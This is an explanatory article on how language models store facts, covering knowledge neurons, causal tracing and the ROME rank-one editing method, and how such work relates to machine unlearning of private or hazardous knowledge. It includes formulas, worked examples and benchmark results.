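# From locating and editing facts in language models to unlearning hazardous knowledge

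## How a language model stores facts, and what editing and unlearning mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights (billions of numbers), until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, and the model learns to reproduce many facts in the process. No table inside the model lists these facts, so a developer who wants to correct one or remove a whole body of knowledge has no obvious place to make the change. Two research fields address this problem. Model editing changes what a trained model answers about a chosen fact. Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law drove much of the early work on unlearning. Since 2024, safety researchers have also applied it to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause serious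 harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### One prompt on its way through a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a prompt nearly identical to "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the GPT models they studied reliably complete it with "Seattle".

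The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the hidden state, and the model's layers revise it one after another. GPT-2 XL, the model in much of the early work, has 48 layers. Each layer makes two additions to the hidden state h at a position:

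new h = old h + a + m

The term a comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each position takes in a weighted mix of what the earlier positions hold, but nothing from later ones. The state over "Needle" can therefore reflect the words "The Space Needle" but not "is in the city of", so whatever the network retrieves about the Space Needle at that position can't depend on which fact the rest of the prompt calls for.

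The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The function then sets the negative numbers to zero or close to it, and each number in the resulting list is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token, "of", into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and "Seattle" gets the highest.

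### The MLP layer as a memory

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of what they do with them. Neuron number i has a key kᵢ, its row in the first matrix, and a value vector vᵢ, its row in the second. The layer compares its input x with every key, and the closeness of each match sets that neuron's activation mᵢ. The output is then the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation (leaving out a constant term):

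MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The first matrix matches patterns, and the second supplies what to add when a pattern matches. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing. If a single neuron stored a fact, its key might match Seattle landmarks and its value vector might push the output toward "Seattle". Correcting the fact would then mean rewriting one row of one matrix.

The evidence for the keys is stronger than the evidence for that picture. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students who read these openings found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", while the upper layers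 had more keys that responded to a topic, such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the next word in the text that best matched the key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers. In later layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%) but means that nearly all the neurons still failed the test. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. The layer adds their value vectors together, and in at least 68% of cases the top prediction from that sum differed from the top prediction of every individual value vector in the layer.

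This account still holds for newer models, with refinements. Current MLP layers usually have a third matrix, a gate that scales each activation up or down, but their output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so facts are spread out, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

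Models also rely on attention to recall facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) blocked parts of the computation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 1,200 factual prompts each, and identified three steps. First, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at its last token. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's hidden state comes to favor "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Next, information from the words that express the relation ("is in the city of") moves to the final position. Attention in the upper layers then transfers the matching attribute from the subject to that position. This last step appeared in roughly 70% of predictions. The attention parameters often encoded links between subjects and attributes, so the MLP layers are not the only place facts are stored.

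Early MLP layers may not be the main store of facts in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed their importance in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The study used only 100 facts per model, and two of its interventions gave conflicting results. Restoring the early attention states in Qwen brought the right answer back, but cutting them out barely hurt it. The paper attributes this conflict to the cutting technique and reports that a blunter one agrees with the restoration result. Even so, findings about where GPT-2 stores facts do not necessarily apply to other models.

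### Facts, and three things one might do to them

Nearly all of this research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The researcher gives the model the subject and relation and checks whether it predicts the object. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used triples such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) to search for the few neurons that express a given fact, which they named knowledge neurons.

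The triple format is convenient but narrow. A triple has a direction, and Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits. The format also fits poorly with anything longer than a sentence, such as a laboratory procedure.

Localization means identifying the parts of a model responsible for a given fact or behavior. Model editing means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. Locate-then-edit methods localize a fact in order to edit it. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one new fact into one MLP matrix. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch.

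Replacing, suppressing and removing a fact have different effects on a model. Suppose a developer wants to get the Space Needle's location out of a model. An edit could replace Seattle with Paris in the model's answers. Suppression would make the model refuse to answer or produce nonsense, while its weights still linked the tower to Seattle. Removal would delete that link, so the model's answer would be a guess, as it would be for a tower absent from its training data. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) formalize removal using a hypothetical second model, retrained from scratch without the data in question. They define unlearning as bringing the first model's outputs as close as possible to the second's.

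Direct questions alone may not show whether a fact has been removed from a model or only suppressed. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, including that the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. One method they tested, RMU, is a 2024 technique that pushes a model's internal states in a random direction on the text to be forgotten. With an older training set, RMU cut the share of facts the model revealed under direct questions from 92% to 4%, but the model still revealed all 25 when the questions were reversed ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"). Better training data greatly improved most of the other methods in the study but did little for RMU.

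Whether suppression is good enough depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand real removal, while keeping harmful knowledge out of a model's answers may require only suppression. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removal may not achieve suppression. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, retrain, and still have a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because models generalize from what remains. Similarly, a developer can delete a scientific paper on designing viruses from a dataset, but no well-defined operation on the dataset deletes the model's ability to work out what the paper says.

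Editing and unlearning overlap, since an edit that changes the model's answer to "I don't know" is a form of suppression. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) observes that researchers still often treat them as separate problems. The two also have separate testing traditions.

### How researchers test an edit, and how they test forgetting

An edit must pass three tests, which *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) calls reliability, generalization and locality. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization means that it also gives the new answer when that prompt is reworded. Locality, which many papers call specificity, means that the edit leaves other facts unchanged.

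Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset for this, with 21,919 false statements to write into a model. Each comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighboring subjects. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should rate "Paris" as likelier than "Seattle" for the Space Needle, under any phrasing, and should still rate "Seattle" as likelier for other Seattle landmarks. The prompts about neighboring subjects make the dataset hard. Earlier benchmarks checked an unrelated fact chosen more or less at random, which an edit is unlikely to disturb even when it seriously damages what the model knows about neighboring subjects.

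Passing any two of the tests is fairly easy. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement, made GPT-J give the new answer every time and carried over to 97% of the paraphrases, but it also made the model get nearly 90% of the neighboring prompts wrong. When Meng and colleagues limited how far each weight could move, the model still answered most neighboring prompts correctly, but the edit held under fewer than half of the paraphrases. Rewording remains a problem, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes generalization as far from satisfactory. The paper's explanation is that the sentence an editor supplies does not determine what the model should say in remote or complicated cases, so many different edited models fit it equally well, and which one results depends on the quirks of the editing algorithm.

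Unlearning uses a forget set, the data whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which behavior should stay the same. Many methods train on both at once, with one loss term that pushes the model away from the forget set and another that preserves its behavior on the retain set. The two sets are clearly separated in TOFU, a common benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) marked 10% of them for forgetting and the other 90% for keeping.

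In practice, as Peleg and colleagues point out, the retain set is everything else the model knows, which nobody can write down. A model that should forget the Challenger disaster should still be able to give the year of the shuttle's first flight and the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. After training on the older dataset with five of the six methods they tried, models could no longer identify the first letter to repeat in the word "Challenger". The forget set can be just as hard to specify. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) considers a request to stop a model from reproducing a song when no one knows which of the documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus taught it the words. The paper finds that the choice of data determines both what a model can unlearn and what else the unlearning damages.

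Incomplete lists would matter less if the developer knew where in the network the knowledge was. If a fact is stored in a small set of value vectors, the developer could change only those and leave the rest of the model untouched, including everything that nobody thought to put in the retain set. Lee and colleagues describe this as the core assumption of localized unlearning, which selects a region of the weights and changes only that region. Location might also matter for thoroughness, since a method that never changes the weights where a fact is stored may only block access to it. But hundreds of value vectors contribute to each layer's output, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one adds, so changes in quite different places might produce the same new behavior. Ren and colleagues define unlearning by the ideal of retraining without the data, which doesn't require knowing where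 anything is stored. It is therefore unclear whether a developer must know where a model stores a piece of knowledge in order to remove it.

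## 2021: Knowledge neurons and the first erasure of facts

In 2021 Dai and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft Research, tested the idea that a few value vectors hold each fact. They searched a language model for the neurons behind individual facts, then overwrote some facts and tried to erase others by changing a few value vectors, without further training. The first version of their study used a sample of 1,700 facts, and the revised version, published in 2022, covered 27,738.

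### How the search works

The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018 to fill in blanks in text. Unlike the GPT models, BERT reads the words on both sides of the blank. The version in the study has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. For the triple (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku), the query is "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___". The search covers only the neurons' activity at the position of the blank.

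For each query, every neuron gets an attribution score, which measures how much the neuron contributes to the right answer:

score = w × ∫ P′(αw) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Here w is the neuron's actual activation on this query. P is the probability BERT gives to "Baku" when the researcher holds the neuron at a chosen activation, and P′ is the slope of P, or how fast that probability changes as the activation changes. As α runs from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to w, and the integral adds up the slopes along the way. The slope at w alone could mislead, because a neuron might have done a great deal to make "Baku" likely and still show a slope near zero if the probability of "Baku" is already close to 1.

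Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. If a neuron's actual activation is 2, they take the slope at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, average the 20 slopes, and multiply by 2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral is the probability of the right answer at the neuron's actual activation minus the probability with the neuron set to zero. If BERT gives "Baku" a probability of 50% normally and 30% with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.2.

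A neuron might score high because it responds to the grammar of the query, or to the word "is", rather than to anything about Azerbaijan. So the researchers repeated the scoring on differently worded queries for the same fact. These came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation, such as "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[X] is a product of [Y]". The researchers dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34. For each query they kept the neurons whose score was at least a set fraction of the highest score, and then kept only the neurons that passed in a large enough share of the queries. This should remove neurons that respond to one particular wording and keep those tied to the fact. They called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons.

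The revised version reports an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, a figure that is mostly a consequence of the settings. The researchers first required a neuron to pass in 70% of the queries, then raised or lowered that requirement in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons fell between two and five. The first version used fixed cutoffs and reported 5.99 neurons per fact. Neither average is an estimate of how many neurons BERT needs to recall a fact, such as that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan.

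### Silencing and doubling the neurons

Dai and colleagues checked whether the neurons mattered by setting their activations to zero and measuring the probability of the correct answer. It fell by 29% on average, while doubling the activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 60% would drop to about 43% and might well still be BERT's first choice.

Silencing these neurons was almost certain to lower the probability of the right answer, because the search selected them for that effect. The effect on other facts is more informative. In the first version of the study, silencing the neurons cut the probability of the right answer by 37% but that of a randomly chosen unrelated fact by only 0.39%, which shows that BERT does not need them for every query.

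The researchers also tested the neurons on sentences they hadn't used to find them. For each fact, they collected ten sentences from the web that contained both names, such as "Azerbaijan" and "Baku", and hid the second name. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on these sentences, compared with 0.020 on sentences that contained only the first name. This comparison isn't quite fair, because in the second group the researchers hid a random word, so BERT was no longer predicting "Baku". A comparison within the first group is more convincing. The neurons for Azerbaijan's capital had an activation of 9.40 on a sentence that began "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan", which states the fact, but only 0.54 on "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan", which names both places without stating it.

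Some of the neurons served more than one fact. The paper lists the knowledge neurons for a few examples, and neuron 1122 in layer 10 appears both for the capital of Azerbaijan and for the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, which is Vienna. The two facts have no subject, relation or object in common, but both have a city as the answer, so this neuron may contribute something like a signal to name a city.

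Most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers, close to the output. BERT may store facts there, or the search may have missed where BERT retrieves them, because it covered only the position of the blank. If BERT works at all like the GPT models that Geva and colleagues later analyzed, it retrieves facts about Azerbaijan in earlier layers, at the position of the word "Azerbaijan", and attention then moves the answer to the blank. In that case, the search would have found only the neurons that help put the answer into words. Dai and colleagues usually wrote that knowledge neurons "express" a fact, which is a safer claim than that they store it.

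### Rewriting a fact and erasing a relation

Having found a fact's neurons, Dai and colleagues edited their value vectors directly. BERT chooses a word by comparing its final hidden state with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary (the vector that represents the word), so adding a word's embedding to a value vector makes that word more likely whenever the neuron is active. To update a fact, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each value vector and added the embedding of the new one:

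new v = old v − embedding of old answer + embedding of new answer

In one example, BERT completed "Steve Jobs works for" with "Microsoft", and editing four value vectors changed this to "Apple". Over a larger set of facts in the paper's revised version, the update succeeded in 34% of cases. That is remarkable for a change to about four vectors, but far too low for anyone who needs to correct a particular fact. Meng and colleagues included the method in their comparisons when they introduced ROME a year later.

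The second kind of edit erased a whole relation at once. The researchers said they wanted to remove private information from models, so they chose place of birth, country of citizenship, occupation and work location, which are private for ordinary people even if they are public for celebrities. Erasure for privacy was therefore part of this research from the beginning, before the work on "privacy neurons". For each relation, they found the neurons that recurred most often across its facts and set the value vectors of 20 of them to zero.

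They measured the result by perplexity, a standard metric of how uncertain a language model is. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation, depending on the relation, and by only 1% to 10% on the others. So the damage was fairly specific to the erased relation, which is a goal of model editing.

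The rise in perplexity doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. If perplexity here measures BERT's uncertainty about the missing answer, an increase of 141% means that the typical probability of the right answer fell by a little under 60%, and an increase of 37% means a fall of about a quarter. A model can lose that much confidence and still give the right answer. Perplexity also rises when an edit disrupts the model's output without changing what it stores. The small changes on other relations are evidence against general damage, but BERT could still store people's birthplaces and have become worse at producing them when asked in this way.

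The first version of the study erased facts slightly differently, by replacing the value vectors with the embedding of the token for an unknown word. It reported how often BERT still answered correctly afterward.

| Relation | Neurons changed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% |
| Country of citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% |
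| Work location | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% |

For two of the four relations, BERT had almost nothing to erase. For example, it gave the correct occupation for about one person in a hundred. For the other two, it still gave many of the right answers after the erasure, including more than 60% of the citizenships it had given correctly before. A regulator or a person who had asked for their data to be deleted would not accept this as deletion. The method also targets everyone's citizenship, while such a person would normally want only their own record deleted.

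All of these tests also used the same kind of query as the search, with a blank that a single word could fill. Dai and colleagues listed this among their limitations and noted that many texts express knowledge more implicitly. They did not ask BERT the questions in reverse or train the edited model further to see whether the answers came back, as later researchers did. The revised abstract calls the work "preliminary studies" and describes the neurons as positively correlated with their facts, where the first version had called them "highly correlated".

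### Do the neurons hold facts or word patterns?

The main criticism came three years later. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on a rule of grammar instead of a fact. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the determiner agrees in number with its noun, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for the neurons behind the choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those".

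The search worked as well for grammar as it had for capitals and birthplaces. It found a single neuron in layer 9 for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and the search narrowed them down to a similar degree. If the method also finds "knowledge neurons" for plural agreement, finding them for the capital of Azerbaijan is weak evidence that BERT has a special store of facts.

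Further results from the plural neuron were harder to reconcile with the idea that such neurons hold knowledge of any kind. Silencing it made BERT less likely to use "two", "both" and "several", although the search had involved none of these words. A neuron for the concept of plurality could explain this, but silencing it also made "scattered" less likely. English grammar doesn't require a plural after "scattered" ("scattered rioting" is fine), though the word appears with plural nouns more often than not. The neuron's effect apparently reflected how often words occur together, which only roughly coincided with the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which may look like facts or rules of grammar without being either.

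Their other objection was that the edits were too weak. Silencing the neurons shifted the probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and the wrong word. For facts, they pointed to the tests in *Editing Large Language Models*, where the knowledge-neuron method made other models give the new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. If the neurons contained the knowledge, changing them should have changed the answers. In their view, these neurons concentrate a lot of relevant information, but the rest of the model still determines the answer.

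Defenders of knowledge neurons can fairly reply that the evidence about word frequency comes from grammar neurons, and that Niu and colleagues extend it to facts because the two kinds of neuron look alike in the search. They can also point to the web sentences, which are more direct evidence about facts and count against the simplest version of the objection, that the neurons for Azerbaijan's capital just respond to "Azerbaijan" and "Baku" appearing together. But the web sentences don't rule out a subtler version. Those that activated the neurons most contained words like "capital", "born" and "official language", which were also in the templates, so the neurons may have responded to those words and not to what the sentence asserted. Dai and colleagues did not run the harder test of using sentences that imply the fact without any of the usual vocabulary.

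One possible explanation for the weak edits is that the neurons hold only part of the fact and other neurons hold the rest. In that case, the search would have found real contributors but far too few of them, and the model could still use the others after four were silenced. This fits with how the researchers adjusted their cutoffs to end up with two to five neurons. It is consistent with the claim that individual neurons carry factual content, but it undermines the claim that made the method attractive, which was that a fact is stored in few enough neurons to edit.

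### The evidence from 2026 on single neurons

By the time Niu and colleagues wrote, most interpretability researchers had given up on single neurons because so many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2026 several groups argued that giving up on neurons had been premature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

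In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. One neuron, for example, responds to the Titanic and, when weakly active, also to other voyages and steam engines. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the new findings as a working hypothesis and says that the number depends on what one counts as a single job.

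Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, found that most neurons in a related Qwen model have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. Written descriptions of the neurons were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated them from random text. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the model's hidden state and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

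These results make it more plausible that Dai and colleagues were looking at meaningful units, and less plausible that neurons in general are mixtures of surface statistics. However, the results come from much newer models than BERT. The 90% figure also concerns how many functions a neuron has, while erasing a fact depends on how many neurons contribute to it and what else those neurons do.

Even a neuron that clearly represents one concept is a poor place to delete a fact, because a fact relates concepts to one another and the neuron doesn't store that relation. The Titanic neuron presumably helps the model answer who built the ship, when it sank and who directed the film. Setting its value vector to zero would affect all of these answers and might not fully remove any of them, because neurons for shipyards, dates and film directors would still contribute.

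Models also use very large numbers of neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost as good. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Most of these neurons will have nothing to do with any particular fact, but the totals show how little of the activity behind an answer a search tuned to return two to five neurons could capture. The tests Shone and Dunlap ran on facts therefore support only half of the original idea. The neurons behind a fact were readable, but there were usually too many of them for such a small edit.

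## 2022: Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Changing about four value vectors was seldom enough to change a model's answer. In 2022 Meng and colleagues, at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, worked with whole MLP layers instead of single neurons, and with GPT models instead of BERT. They developed causal tracing to find which internal states a model depends on when it recalls a fact. Then they built ROME, which writes a new fact into one matrix in the region they had found by tracing. Later methods extended ROME from one fact to thousands, and the damage that builds up over many edits became one of the field's main problems.

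### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model three times. An example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researchers record the hidden state at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise obscures most of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The last run uses the noisy subject again, but at one chosen token and layer the researchers restore the hidden state from the clean run and let the computation continue. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried much of the information needed to predict it.

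Two differences summarize the result:

total effect = P(Seattle) in the clean run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

indirect effect = P(Seattle) with one state restored − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

If the probability is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% after the restoration, the total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect of the restored state is 25 points. Repeating the last run for every token and layer shows which states affect the probability most.

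The noise has to be strong, because much weaker noise left too small a gap between the clean and corrupted runs to measure anything. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors and repeated each run with ten random draws. They also tried integrated gradients, the technique behind Dai and colleagues' attribution scores, and found that it picked up local features of the input but missed the large-scale pattern they had seen with tracing.

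### The end of the subject's name

The main experiment covered 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a state in the last layers at the last token of the prompt brought the answer back, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from those states. The new finding was a second group of important states, much earlier in the computation, at the last token of the subject's name. The largest average indirect effect in this group was 8.7 points, at layer 15, nearly half of the total effect.

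This result alone doesn't show that the model looks up a fact at that position. Restoring the state over "Needle" might only give the model the subject's identity, and the lookup might happen later. In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues again restored a hidden state over the subject's last token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then did almost nothing, while restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs made no such difference. So the middle MLP layers at that token are essential for turning a representation of the subject into one that later layers can get the answer from.

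The researchers also restored the outputs of the MLP and attention layers separately. When they restored ten neighboring layers at a time, the MLP effect at the subject's last token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring just one MLP layer had a negligible effect, so tracing identified a band of layers rather than a single decisive one. The researchers attributed this to information accumulating across layers.

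Some individual cases also differ from the averages. When GPT-2 XL recalls who developed Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name. In one low-confidence case, the model seemed to guess that a musician played the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt, without retrieving anything about the musician. The overall pattern recurred in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though attention mattered more in their first layers.

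Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of a subject and adds properties it has memorized about that subject. These additions would accumulate at the subject's last token, and attention in the upper layers would copy the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, because a 2021 study had found that reordering transformer layers barely changes a model's behavior. If so, tracing identifies a region that stores facts in general but doesn't locate individual facts within it. A 2023 study tested whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where to edit it.

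### Writing one fact into one matrix

ROME tests the storage hypothesis by trying to write a fact into a single middle layer. It uses the words "key" and "value" differently from Geva and colleagues, who gave every neuron a key and a value vector of its own. In ROME, the key k is the complete list of neuron activations that the layer produces at the last token of a subject. The value v is the vector that the layer then adds to the hidden state. The layer's second matrix, W, turns one into the other:

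Wk = v

A matrix W that maps many keys to their values is called a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the matching values, the best W minimizes the total squared difference between WK and V.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key by running the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations at the last token. Averaging keeps the key from depending on what comes before the name.

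The next step is to find a value, a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. Gradient descent searches for this vector while the model's weights stay fixed. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location but not what kind of thing it is.

The remaining problem is to change W so that it maps the new key to the new value while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. Assume that training has already made W the best fit for the old pairs. Then, by the standard least-squares equation,

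WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimize the same error, but under the condition that Ŵk = v exactly. Lagrange's method for problems with such a condition adds one term, in which Λ is a vector still to be determined:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. Writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition Ŵk = v gives

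Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The change to W is a column times a row, which is a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name. The old keys and values appear only through C, which records how heavily the old keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues could estimate C by running the model on a sample of Wikipedia text, since nobody has a list of everything a model has memorized.

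The formula also gives the edit's side effects. For any other key q, the layer's output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. That number is zero for some keys and large for others, typically those that resemble the edited subject's key.

A layer with two neurons and a two-number output shows how this works. Let W be the identity matrix, so the output equals the key, and suppose the layer has stored the key (1, 0) once and the key (0, 1) four times. Then C is diag(1, 4), the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4. The new key is k = (1, 1), and its output should be v = (3, 1).

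- The current output is Wk = (1, 1), so the gap is (2, 0).
- C⁻¹k = (1, 0.25), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1.25.
- Λ = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0).
- The update Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is [[1.6, 0.4], [0, 0]], and the new matrix is [[2.6, 0.4], [0, 1]].

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as required. The output for the rare key (1, 0) shifts by 1.6, and the output for the common key (0, 1) by only 0.4. If C were the identity, so that both keys counted equally, the update would be [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and both outputs would shift by 1. Counting the common key four times, the sum of squared shifts is 3.2 with the right C and 5 with the identity. ROME stores the new pair exactly in both cases, and C determines how much the output for each old key changes.

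In this notation, each column of W is one neuron's value vector. ROME adds a multiple of Λ to each column, and the multiple depends on that neuron's entry in C⁻¹k. ROME can therefore change every value vector in the layer, whereas Dai and colleagues had changed about four per fact.

### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements from CounterFact. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three tests, so a low result on any one test lowers it sharply. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, and MEND trains an additional network to predict the weight changes.

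| Method | Overall score | New answer preferred | Also under paraphrase | Neighboring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

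ROME was the only method that did well on all three tests. Editing knowledge neurons barely improved on leaving the model alone.

The researchers also applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation of the storage hypothesis. The result is good evidence that a middle MLP layer can hold a new fact, but weaker evidence that the old fact was stored there, because a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute. This distinction matters for deletion, which other researchers later attempted with ROME.

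The edited models also used the new facts in free text. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. Its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change, but after the same edit with MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too. The model made up the vaccine claim, and the paper warns that even a successful edit leads a model to guess further facts with no basis in evidence. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

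Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale use. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only. The researchers had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

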